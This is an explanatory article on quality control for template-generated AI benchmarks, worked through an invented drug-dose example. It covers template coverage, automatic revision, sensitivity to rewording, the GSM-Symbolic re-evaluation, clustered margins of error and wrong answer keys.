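# Quality control for benchmarks built from templates, automatic revision and human spot checks

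## What template-built benchmarks are and how they are made

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, together with a scoring method, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. For a template-built benchmark, someone who knows the subject writes templates, which are questions with gaps for names and numbers. A program then fills the gaps many times and computes the answer each time, so a few dozen templates can yield thousands of questions. A language model often polishes the wording afterwards, and people read a sample of the result.

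A benchmark score matters mainly as evidence about something wider than the benchmark's own questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes how benchmarks are meant to provide that evidence. Builders name a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it, score the task with a metric, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark's *construct validity* is how well its score supports the claim. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence of construct validity.

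The questions in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that the builder could have asked. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its "generalized accuracy", which is its accuracy over all similar questions. Templates can produce any number of questions, but only of the kinds they can express, so ten thousand questions from four templates are still of only four kinds. A benchmark claims to represent some range of questions, and the *coverage* of its templates is the share of that range they can express.

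### One question, from template to release

Take an invented case. A hospital-software firm wants to know whether a model can do the arithmetic of drug doses, and a pharmacist writes this:

> A patient weighs {weight} kg. The patient is to receive {drug} at {dose} micrograms per kilogram per minute. The infusion bag contains {mass} mg of {drug} in {volume} mL. What is the pump rate in mL per hour? Round to one decimal place.

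A *template* is a question written once with gaps, called *slots*, that a program fills from a list, a number range or a database.

| Slot | Source of values | Value drawn |
|---|---|---|
| drug | list: dopamine, dobutamine | dobutamine |
| mass and volume | database of stock bags, two per drug | 500 mg in 250 mL |
| weight | whole numbers from 45 to 110 | 82 |
| dose | whole numbers from 2 to 10 | 6 |

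With 66 weights, nine doses and four bags, the template can produce 2,376 different questions. The firm will use 50 of them.

Templates vary widely in practice. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), an engineering benchmark, is probably the closest match to the whole procedure. Experts wrote its 150 templates by hand as Python programs, working from textbooks and handbooks. The programs redraw their values until the scenario is physically possible, and a draw can also change the governing equation. For example, one template places two springs either in series or in parallel. For *BenchCAD* (2026), a test on computer-aided design, a domain author wrote 6 to 12 templates for each family of parts and kept to questions whose answers do not depend on scale. Builders can also make templates from existing questions, as with GSM-Symbolic, which *LPDS* (2026) describes as 100 templates from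 100 GSM8K problems.

Next the pharmacist writes the *answer rule*, the formula or program that computes the correct answer from the slot values:

> rate = (60 × weight × dose × volume) ÷ (1,000 × mass)

The 60 converts minutes to hours, and the 1,000 converts milligrams to micrograms. For the values in the table, the rule gives 14.76, which the program rounds to 14.8 and stores as the *answer key*, the answer it uses to score models. The rule and the key should be kept distinct because a mistake in the rule can make the key wrong. If the pharmacist forgets the 60, the key becomes 0.2, and the scoring program will mark 14.8 wrong without any warning.

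Some builders have a model write the rule that computes each answer. In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote question templates about large collections of documents, such as company reports. Language models extracted the relevant figures into a table, and another model call translated each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The result of running the query became the answer key. Lu and colleagues call these keys 100% accurate, which seems too strong, since a query can run without errors and still answer a slightly different question from the one in English.

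The pharmacist also writes a *chain-of-thought guideline*: instructions for the reasoning steps that lead from the question to its answer. ("Chain of thought" is the field's name for reasoning that a model writes out.) Here it has four steps:

1. Multiply weight by dose to get micrograms per minute.
2. Multiply by 60 to get micrograms per hour.
3. Divide the mass of drug in the bag by the volume, and convert to micrograms per mL.
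4. Divide the hourly amount by this concentration. Round only now.

Following the guideline for one question produces the *reference reasoning*, a worked solution that the builder stores with the question. In this example, the steps are 82 × 6 = 492 micrograms per minute; 492 × 60 = 29,520 micrograms per hour; 500 mg in 250 mL is 2,000 micrograms per mL; and 29,520 ÷ 2,000 = 14.76, which rounds to 14.8 mL per hour. In EngTrace, the code that computes the answer also writes out the solution, much as in MedCalc-Bench, a test of clinical calculations. Graders then know the exact value of every intermediate quantity, so they can check a model's steps as well as its final answer.

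Fifty questions in identical stiff phrasing are a poor imitation of how people ask things. So many builders add *automatic revision*, in which a language model rewrites, corrects or filters the generated questions. The dobutamine question might come back like this:

> An 82 kg patient needs dobutamine at 6 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The ward has a 250 mL bag containing 500 mg of the drug. What rate, in mL per hour to one decimal place, should the nurse set on the pump?

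The numbers and units are unchanged, so the answer key is still correct. If the model had cut "per kilogram" as unnecessary, the right answer would have dropped below 1 mL per hour while the key stayed at 14.8. Some builders limit what the reviser can change for this reason. The final-review prompt in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) allows a model at most four small fixes, such as typos and formatting, each no longer than 80 characters, and forbids any change to the answer key. Lu and colleagues had a model paraphrase the templates, while Gull and colleagues skipped that step and took the wording directly from the template code.

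People then do a *spot check*, reviewing a sample of the questions rather than all of them. With 2,000 questions, a builder might read 100. The choice of sample affects which errors the check can find. Lu and colleagues had people verify 1,000 extracted records in each of two domains, which tests the figures in the table but would miss a bad SQL translation. Gull and colleagues sent each template to three experts, who solved by hand one problem generated from it before seeing the stored solution.

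The last step is releasing the benchmark. Some builders publish only the questions, but *BenchCAD* includes 2,400 question-and-answer pairs and the source code of its templates, so anyone can generate a new set from different values.

Suppose the firm repeats this process until it has 40 templates, for tablets, dilutions, drips and so on, and generates 50 questions from each. Its benchmark then has 2,000 questions, and each template accounts for 2.5% of the score.

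### Why builders work this way

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built *ToolQA* to test whether models can answer questions using tools such as calculators and database queries. They reasoned that experts write good questions but work slowly, while a model working alone writes some questions that have no answer, some that rely on facts missing from the data, and some that are too easy to require a tool. They therefore had ChatGPT propose templates, and people kept those whose questions a model could not answer from memory but could answer from the data. One template they kept was "Did the flight from {Origin} to {Dest} on {Date} get canceled or diverted?" A program filled the slots from a table of about four million flights, and a short chain of database operations returned the answer.

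The 117 templates produced 1,430 questions, about 12 each on average, and another 100 came straight from GSM8K. The number of questions per template varied widely. A single template produced all 100 of the easy questions about scientific papers.

Computation is a tiny part of the cost. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, report about $0.005 and 0.4 minutes per question for BenchMaker, a system in which a model writes multiple-choice questions and checks its own work at each step. At that rate, 2,000 questions would cost $10 and take about 13 hours if the model wrote them one after another. BenchMaker does not use templates, so its price is only a guide, but filling slots costs practically nothing, and a template pipeline may call a model only for revision. Most of the cost is expert time, which the experts spend on 40 templates instead of 2,000 questions.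 In its January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST recommends automated benchmarks in general on similar grounds, as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but concedes that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

Templates also give the author some control over difficulty. Zhuang and colleagues wrote 55 easy templates, which mostly ask for one piece of information, and 62 hard ones, which require steps such as averaging or comparing. The best score in their 2023 tests was 43.1% on the easy questions and 8.2% on the hard ones. Asking a model for harder questions works much less well. When Yuan and colleagues tried it on general-knowledge questions, the correlation between requested and actual difficulty was only 0.021. However, the template author controls the number and kind of steps, and a strong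 model may not find a longer problem harder. All eleven models that Gull and colleagues tested did worse on the advanced templates than on the easy ones, but the gap ranged from 18 percentage points to less than one.

Templates also supply fresh questions. Fixed questions leak into training data, after which a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. A builder with templates can draw new values the day before a test, though this is only a partial defence because the structure of the problem stays the same. Repeated draws also show how consistently a model solves a problem, which a single question cannot. Gull and colleagues gave each model 15 versions of every problem. Every model solved at least one version of at least 145 of the 150 templates, but the share of templates for which a model solved all 15 versions ranged from 31% to 90%.

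### Hand-written and freely generated questions

The older way to build a benchmark is to have experts write every question. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer. Its questions are far more varied than any set of 40 templates could produce.

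Benchmarks written by hand also contain errors. Mathematicians write and vet each problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. After a second review of a random subsample, Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the benchmark, reported that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The two counts may use different thresholds for an error, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Errors in handwritten problems also tend to have little in common, so correcting one problem is almost no help in finding errors in the others, and someone has to recheck every problem.

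At the other extreme, a model writes both the questions and the answers. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Deutsche Bank in which people supply only the types of question. One model proposes topics and writes the questions, and another scores them from 1 to 10. Questions that score below 8 go back with feedback for another attempt, and the system discards those that still fail after several rounds. Answers go through the same loop. This approach is flexible and needs hardly any human labour, but no formula produces the answers, so one model has to judge another's work.

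Experts who review model-written drafts tend to change a lot. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a practising internist reviewed all 160 questions that a model had drafted and an automatic verifier had checked; 40 of them carry a correction. *EpiBench*'s editors (2026), working on a test of multi-step research tasks, kept 8% of the model's drafts unchanged and rebuilt 26% from scratch, including the source papers. Some of these changes were surely improvements rather than repairs. BenchMaker did better. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 of its questions by hand and found six faulty, three with a wrong key and three with no correct option. That is 7.5%, although with a sample of 80 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%.

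### One mistake, fifty questions

Bean and colleagues advise builders to verify every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets. The best argument for using templates is that one pharmacist can read 40 of them closely, while few teams will do the same for 2,000 questions.

Suppose 7.5% of the firm's 2,000 questions are faulty, the rate in BenchMaker's sample. If a model wrote the questions freely, the 150 faults are more or less separate, and a reviewer who reads 40 questions at random will come across about three and leave the other 147 in place. If the questions come from templates, three bad templates can account for all 150 faults. A reviewer who reads one question from each template could catch all three, provided the error is visible in any single question, and correcting those templates would fix all 150 questions.

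If the reviewer misses them, however, template errors do more damage than scattered ones. Yuan and colleagues work out what faulty questions do to a comparison between two models. Let *K* be the faulty share, and assume both models do equally well on the faulty questions. Then

> true gap = observed gap ÷ (1 − *K*)

With *K* at 7.5%, an observed lead of 3 points corresponds to a true lead of about 3.2. The errors change the scores slightly but not the ranking.

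The assumption is reasonable for scattered mistakes but much less so for template errors such as the missing 60. A model that handles the units correctly has all 50 answers from that template marked wrong, while a model that makes the pharmacist's mistake has all 50 marked right. The worse model gains 2.5 points, and because this happens on every draw, the gain looks like steady skill.

Patterns in the questions can mislead in the same way. An *artefact* is a pattern that comes from how the benchmark was made rather than from the ability it tests. It becomes a *shortcut* when a model can use it to get the right answer without that ability. This happened in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms. If one template has such a pattern, all 50 of its questions contain the shortcut.

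Gull and colleagues therefore certified the templates themselves. They first had three language models screen the code and some sample questions. After they revised what the models flagged, 147 of the 150 templates passed. Human experts then read the templates, and a majority of them rejected 15 of those 147. At 15 questions per template, that would have been 225 suspect questions in a test of 2,250. All 150 templates had their experts' unanimous approval after six rounds of review and repair.

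## Choosing templates: what they cover and how many are needed

A benchmark's templates can be free of errors and still cover the wrong questions. The hospital-software firm might have 40 correct templates, all about adults on infusion pumps, while nurses mostly ask about children and tablets. The score would then be accurate for a much narrower range of questions than the firm wants to know about. So the builder has to decide which templates to write and how many. These decisions are connected because each template is in effect one sample from the range of questions the benchmark should represent, and drawing fifty questions from it comes close to taking the same sample fifty times.

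### Four kinds of coverage

A set of templates can fail to cover the claimed range in at least four ways, and a builder who checks only the list of topics will miss most of them.

| Kind of coverage | What it concerns | A gap in the drug-dose benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The topics of the questions | No questions about tablets |
| Forms of question | What a question asks for, and in what format | Every question asks for a rate; none asks whether a prescribed rate is wrong |
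| Slot values | The names and numbers that fill the gaps | Weights start at 45 kg, which leaves out most children |
| Difficulty | The number of steps, and any missing or irrelevant facts | Every question supplies exactly the facts needed |

Gaps in subject matter are easy to overlook because benchmarks tend to have broad names. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool that takes a description of a use, such as writing a function in Python, and retrieves matching questions from about 70,000 in more than 20 benchmark suites. They tested it on 20 broad skills, each in six variants that differed in only one respect, and had a language model judge whether the retrieved questions were relevant. The judge rated 87% relevant for Python, 29% for Java and 10% for Go, which suggests that a "coding" score from these suites largely reflects performance in Python. The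 percentages are rough because the judge agreed only weakly to moderately with human raters on individual questions, but a plain keyword search showed the same pattern.

The form of a question can matter as much as its topic. Diddee and colleagues also compared how eight models ranked on different questions about the same subject. Models near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when asked to complete a passage about it. A firm that tests only "calculate the rate" questions should therefore be slow to assume that the model that scores best will also be best at spotting a wrong rate in a prescription.

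Slot values are the easiest to check because the program holds the full list. The builder should compare their whole distribution with real values, not just the range. If the program draws weights evenly from 45 to 110 kg, a patient of 108 kg turns up as often as one of 70 kg, although 70 kg is more common on a real ward. The comparison should also cover combinations of values, such as a low weight with a high dose.

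The author's own difficulty labels are a poor guide. Running a few models of different strength and looking at their scores on each template works better. A template that every model solves every time doesn't help compare them, but the builder may want to keep it if real users often ask that question.

### Measuring coverage against real questions

The most direct way to measure coverage is to collect real questions and count how many the templates can express. The people who collect them should not have seen the templates, or they will tend to pick questions that fit. The firm could ask three wards to log every dose calculation for a fortnight, or take questions from the pharmacy's helpline. Ideally it does this before the pharmacist starts writing templates, and shows the pharmacist only half of the questions, as a source of ideas. Only the unseen half gives a fair measurement of coverage.

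Two people then separately try to produce each locked question from a template. A question fits if some template is for the same quantity, computes it correctly, and has slots that allow the question's values, even if the wording differs. The pair should record how often they disagreed, because a high rate would mean that their definition of "fits" is too loose.

Suppose the locked half has 200 questions and the templates can express 124 of them, or 62%. With a sample of 200, the true share could plausibly be from about 55% to 69%. Another 26 questions would fit if the weight slot allowed lower values. The remaining 50 do not fit any template: 22 require finding the mistake in an existing prescription, 17 involve switching a patient from one drug to another, and 11 leave out a fact, so the right response is to ask for it.

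The firm should publish this list along with the percentage, because readers need the list to judge whether the gaps matter. A hospital that wants a model to catch prescribing errors, for example, would see that the benchmark has no questions about them. Rare questions may also deserve more weight than their share suggests if a wrong answer could kill someone.

Coverage also limits what a score can show about accuracy on real questions. If the templates cover 62% of real questions and a model gets 90% on questions of the kinds covered, its accuracy on all real questions could be anywhere from 56% (if it fails everything else) to 94% (if it gets everything else right). Neither extreme is likely, but the benchmark provides no evidence to narrow the range.

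Once the pharmacist has used the list of failures to write new templates, measuring coverage again requires new questions. The original 200 will fit better simply because the pharmacist wrote templates to fit them.

Published template benchmarks that report such a figure are hard to find. One reason is surely that real questions are often private, or do not exist yet because the product is new. The builder then has to rely on expert judgement about what people will ask, and can record that judgement as quotas.

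### Quotas and diversity measures

A *quota* fixes what share of the questions should be of a given type. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes DataMorgana, a tool that uses this approach to generate test questions for systems that answer from a company's documents. The user, normally someone who knows the field and not an AI specialist, sets up several groups of categories, for example the type of answer (a short fact or an open discussion), the phrasing, and the kind of person asking. Each category has a probability. For every new question, the tool picks a document, draws one category from each group, and tells a language model to write a question that matches them all.

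Filice and colleagues compared generated questions with ones that medical experts had written about research papers on coronaviruses. The experts' questions were short, for example "What is RANBP2?" A model given only a paper and a standard instruction wrote long, detailed questions, often with two parts. When given quotas for short phrasing and a researcher as the user, it wrote questions much more like the experts', such as "Is COVID more infectious than MERS?"

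Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the difference, because individually good questions can still form an unrepresentative set. When a judge model rated 200 questions from each method for this set of papers, the plain method scored at least 99% on fluency, clarity and conciseness. It also scored higher than DataMorgana, 98% to 89%, on whether the source document could answer the question.

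Quotas set separately for each group can produce unrealistic combinations. DataMorgana draws from each group independently, so if 30% of questions concern tablets and 30% come from doctors, 9% will be doctors' questions about tablets, even if doctors hardly ever ask about tablets. Where the builder has some real questions, it is safer to set quotas for the combinations. A builder can also meet a quota for questions with a single template, as happened with ToolQA's easy questions about scientific papers. Each category should therefore have a minimum number of templates as well.

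Builders often also report diversity measures. Filice and colleagues distinguish lexical diversity (words), syntactic diversity (sentence structure) and semantic diversity (meaning), and report that DataMorgana did better than existing tools on all three. Such measures are useful for detecting monotony, since low scores show that the questions are alike.

High values prove much less. If a language model rewrites the dobutamine question fifty times, with chatty nurses and terse doctors, the wording and sentence structure will vary a great deal, but all fifty questions will still have the same answer rule. Semantic measures help only somewhat, because they usually reflect the overall topic of the text. They can register a large difference when the patient moves from a hospital to a veterinary clinic, even though the calculation stays the same, and almost none when "per kilogram" is deleted,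 which changes the calculation.

For a template benchmark, the number of different answer rules and the share of questions that each one accounts for are a simpler and better measure than a diversity score. If half of the 2,000 questions share one rule, a high diversity score does not make up for it.

### Rewording a template

Wording also matters because a model may respond differently to two versions of what is meant to be the same question. The best-known evidence comes from tests of social bias. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) took templates from four published tests and made small changes to them, such as changing the tense, substituting a synonym or switching between active and passive voice. A group of experts voted on which changes kept the meaning close enough. The paper tested RoBERTa-base, a small language model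 from 2019.

One of the four tests measured whether a model links personality traits with men more than with women. It used a single template, "[person] is [trait]". With that wording, the model associated 21% of negative traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 71%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 3%. The average over the reworded templates was 55%, a relative increase of 162%.

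Another test asked whether one sentence follows from another when an occupation in the first becomes a gendered word in the second. The right answer is always "neutral". The test had about two million questions, again generated from a single template. With the original wording, the model answered "neutral" 11 percentage points less often when the gendered word was female. In the passive voice, it answered "neutral" 17.5 points more often for female words, so the apparent bias changed direction. By another measure on the same test, the average gap shrank by 81%. The large number of questions didn't prevent this problem, because they all shared the wording that caused the original result.

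The third test, on sentiment, was somewhat less sensitive to rewording. Seshadri and colleagues found that 13 of 40 reworded templates changed the verdict, and in nine of those 13 the bias against women was no longer statistically significant. Some of their changes also altered the meaning slightly, such as switching between "was" and "is".

The models behind these results are now out of date. In November 2026, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (*Seeing Is Locating*) ran a rewording test on two current commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14. Both were used as *decision models*, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They rated the residents of places around the world on traits such as intelligence. Infant mortality was the measure of poverty, so a negative correlation between the ratings and infant mortality meant that a model rated people in poorer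 places lower.

The worry, slightly different from the one in 2022, was that a developer could have trained a model to look unbiased under the template's exact wording, which had been public since 2024. Wongso and colleagues therefore tested four alternatives on 500 places: a reworded introduction, paraphrased traits, a scale from 1 to 5, and a reversed scale on which 0 was the highest rating. If a developer had trained for the test, the bias should have been weakest under the original wording.

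For Jev-1.14, the correlation between intelligence ratings and infant mortality stayed between −0.72 and −0.76 under all five wordings when the model was given only coordinates, and between −0.83 and −0.90 when it was given place names. GPT-6 Luna's correlation varied more, ranging from −0.21 to −0.58 with coordinates and disappearing on the reversed scale with place names. Its refusal rate with coordinates also rose from 10% to 61% on that scale.

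However, the reversed scale was probably more than a rewording. Jev-1.14 could normally rank places by their actual infant mortality but failed to do so when the scale ran backwards, so some of the change must come from confusion about the instructions. Under every other wording, both models showed the same direction of bias. This is reassuring, but it covers only one published template and two models, so wording may still matter elsewhere. A builder can easily check by writing three or four versions of each template, by hand or with a language model, and reporting the scores for each version separately.

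### GSM-Symbolic

The argument over *GSM-Symbolic*'s changes to numbers and names shows how much a set of templates can support. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark by turning each of 100 randomly chosen questions from the GSM8K test set into a template. They replaced the names and numbers with slots and added conditions to keep the question sensible. A common condition was that numbers must divide evenly so that the answer is whole, since these are school problems.

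A program then checked that no original values remained in the template, that these values met all the conditions, and that putting them back gave the original answer. The researchers generated 50 versions of each template and reviewed ten per template by hand. After testing the models, they also reread every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

They divided the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 tests, each with one question from each of the 100 templates. They gave the tests to 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview.

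Scores varied from test to test, although only names and numbers differed. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 apart. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was in the upper part of the model's range on the new tests or above it. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into training data. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did.

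They also made the problems harder by adding clauses. One template asks for the price of a phone call that gets cheaper after ten minutes, and the harder versions add another price cut and then a discount. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82% to 65% with one extra clause and to 45% with two. In a final experiment, they added a clause that should not change the answer. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Every model did worse on these questions than on the standard ones, and even o1-preview dropped from 93% to 77%.

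From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. The paper became a standard reference for that view.

### What survived the re-evaluation

Chance alone would produce some variation between tests. If a model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on tests of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Gemma2-9B averaged 79%, but the standard deviation of its scores was only 3.0 points, because every test contained the same mixture of easy and hard templates.

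Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a pupil who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so the comparison to a coin is wrong. They also showed that Gemma2-9B sometimes failed a question with new names after solving the original. Their argument seems right, and the inconsistency is real. But the size of the spread does not show that the inconsistency is unusually large, and it can come from carelessness as well as from a lack of understanding.

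The reported drop from the original questions has held up less well. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score as if the original were exact, but it came from only 100 questions and was also subject to chance. After critics pointed this out, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an appendix accepting that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, though they do not share those assumptions.

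Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main test on 20 of the open models. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty to estimate whether the new versions are harder than the original. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the analysis 2,000 times, each time on a random selection of whole templates. The drop was significant at the usual 5% level for eight of the 20 models. With 20 tests, some drops can appear significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, only phi-2's drop, from 60% to 40%, was still significant.

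Even so, 19 of the 20 scores fell, which seems unlikely to be luck. Because the models all answered the same 100 original questions, nearly every score would fall if those questions were slightly easier than the new versions. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new versions were larger on average. Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened the ranges slightly to get enough valid draws, and believed that this did not matter. In the re-evaluation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models once the size of the numbers was taken into account. The new values did not match the ones they replaced, which is a failure of slot-value coverage.

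Some of the original figures also look wrong. The results table gives identical scores and standard deviations on the new questions for the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, which is probably a copying error. That would explain why base Gemma-7B appeared to fall from 50% to 26%, whereas Długosz and colleagues measured a change from 48.0% to 47.7%.

Phi-2 did clearly worse on the new versions. Some other models may have too, but the evidence for a general decline is weak. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7 points in the re-evaluation, and the result was not significant. This doesn't rule out a real decline, because a hundred original questions are too few to detect a drop of that size reliably.

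The findings about added clauses are more reliable. Długosz and colleagues did not retest them, and most of the drops in score are much too big to be sampling error. It is less clear that the drops show a general inability to reason. Longer problems are harder for people too, and o1-preview scored between 93% and 95% however many relevant clauses there were, which is difficult to reconcile with such an inability. Irrelevant clauses lowered every model's score, but a reader might reasonably assume that a detail in a school problem is meant to be used. All the models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

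### Why questions from one template are not independent

Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates because a model's answers to questions from the same template tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a model will get nearly all of the 50 dobutamine questions right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether it converts minutes to hours. After the first few answers, the rest are fairly predictable, so they add little information.

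Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview 50 people in each of 40 villages, because neighbours resemble one another. They deal with it by calculating a *design effect*, the factor by which the clustering inflates the variance of the result:

> design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of questions per template, assumed to be the same for all templates, and *ρ* (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how alike the results are within a template. If *ρ* is 0, knowing one answer from a template doesn't help predict another, and the design effect is 1. If *ρ* is 1, a model gets either all of a template's questions right or all of them wrong, and the design effect is *m*, so 50 questions from one template give no more information than one. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, which is the number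 of independent questions that would carry the same information.

For the firm's benchmark, *m* is 50. If *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 2,000 questions carry about as much information as 2,000 ÷ 15.7 ≈ 127 independent ones.

This has a large effect on the margin of error. For an accuracy *p* and an effective sample size *n*, the usual 95% margin is

> margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

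If a model scores 70%, the correct margin of error is 8 points. Treating all 2,000 questions as independent gives a margin of only 2 points, and a firm relying on that figure might choose one model over another because of a 3-point lead that could easily be due to chance.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but a realistic one. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not report *ρ*, but it is possible to work it out from their results. Each of their tests had one version of every template, so the spread between tests reflects only the variation within templates. With *T* templates and a standard deviation *SD* between tests, both scores and *SD* written as fractions,

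> *ρ* = 1 − *T* × *SD*² ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))

For Gemma2-9B, this is 1 − 100 × 0.0299² ÷ (0.791 × 0.209), or about 0.46. Across the models, the values range from about 0.2 to 0.6. The firm's effective sample would be 185 questions at the low end of that range and 66 at the high end, with margins of about 7 and 11 points.

The builder can calculate the margin without estimating *ρ*. If every template has the same number of questions, the builder can compute the model's accuracy on each of the 40 templates, take the standard deviation of those accuracies, and divide by √40. The result is a *clustered standard error*, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin. In the example, the 40 accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 26 points, which gives the same margin of 8.

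To compare two models, the builder should take the difference between their scores on each template and apply the same calculation to the 40 differences. The effect of templates that are hard for both models then largely cancels out, so the margin for the difference is often smaller than the margins for the separate scores would suggest.

The small margin is nearly right in only one case, when the firm cares just about these 40 kinds of question. The choice of templates then adds no uncertainty, and the margin from the values drawn is about 1.7 points. NIST makes a similar distinction between fixed-benchmark and generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a benchmark score mean it to apply beyond the kinds of question tested, so they need the wider margin.

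### How many templates to write

The design effect makes it fairly easy to see where to focus effort. All rows below assume 70% accuracy and *ρ* = 0.3.

| Templates | Questions from each | Total questions | Effective sample size | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 127 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 130 | 7.9 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 541 | 3.9 |

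With 40 templates, going from 10 questions each to 100 barely reduces the margin of error. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by *ρ*, the correlation between results on questions from the same template. Here *ρ* is about 0.3, so the limit is 133. Spreading 2,000 questions over 200 templates instead of 40 cuts the margin by half.

A builder can also calculate the number of templates from the precision needed. At 70% accuracy, a margin of error of 5 points requires an effective sample of about 323, or roughly 120 templates with 10 questions each. A margin of 3 points requires about 330 templates. That many templates is a lot of work for one pharmacist, so a small team may have to accept the wider margin and report it.

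Scores for parts of a benchmark need the most caution. If four of the firm's 40 templates concern tablets, the 200 tablet questions give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the margin of error on the tablet score is about 25 points. ToolQA's easy questions about scientific papers all come from a single template, so we can't estimate how much results would differ with another template, or calculate a margin of error for the wider topic.

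Extra questions from the same template still help measure consistency and expose errors that occur only for certain values. Ten or fifteen per template will often be enough to measure consistency, and the builder can generate more to check for errors without including them in the score.

More templates also help only if they are really different. A pharmacist trying to reach 200 might take the 40 existing ones and make five versions of each, with a new drug or setting. Models would tend to pass or fail these versions together because they share an answer rule, so the effective sample size would hardly change. The calculation should then treat all templates with the same rule as one.

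The margin of error also does not account for poor coverage. The formula treats the templates as a random sample of the questions that matter, but experts usually write the ones that come to mind or are easy to program. If nobody thought of children's doses, a thousand more templates for adults would shrink the margin but still leave children's doses untested. The best source for the next template is therefore the list of real questions that did not fit any existing one.

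## Making the answer keys correct

A margin of error accounts for chance in which questions the builder wrote, but not for errors in the answer keys. Adding templates doesn't fix those errors either. A key is wrong if the source values or the answer rule contains a mistake, or if a careful reader would understand the question differently from its author.

### How a key goes wrong

| Cause | Example from the drug-dose benchmark | Check that catches it |
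|---|---|---|
| Bad source data | The stock database lists a 500 mg bag as 50 mg | Compare with a second source |
| Wrong extraction | A model copies a patient's height into the weight slot | Test the type, unit and plausible range of each value; compare a sample with the original text |
| Faulty answer rule | The pharmacist forgets the 60 | A second person writes the rule separately, and a program compares the results |
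| Impossible slot combination | A patient needs 75 mg of a drug sold only in 50 mg capsules, so the key is 1.5 capsules | Write down the conditions that values must meet together; read the most extreme draws |
| Missing information | The question leaves out the volume of the bag | An expert solves the question without seeing the key, and may answer "cannot be computed" |
| Several valid answers | The dose depends on whether the nurse uses actual or ideal body weight | Two experts solve it separately; the question states the convention, or the key accepts both answers |
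| Outdated fact | The recommended maximum dose has changed | Store the date of each value, put a date in the question, and look the value up again before release |

Bad source data is hard to notice because every later step works properly. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for wrong keys and found mistakes that builders had copied from GSM8K and other older datasets, sometimes into many generated versions of one question. A builder who turns existing questions into templates should therefore solve each original again before writing its answer rule.

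Two sources can also disagree. The keys in InfoSeek, a set of questions about images, come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, but models are supposed to find the answers in Wikipedia. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of a question about the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The key is 10 feet, but the article that should support it doesn't contain that figure. The builder could have avoided this by searching the article for the key before accepting the question.

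Some extraction errors are crude enough for a program to catch. In WebQSP, an older set of factual questions, the answer key gives 2005 as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", according to *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025). A program that checks whether answers to "where" questions are places would have rejected this one.

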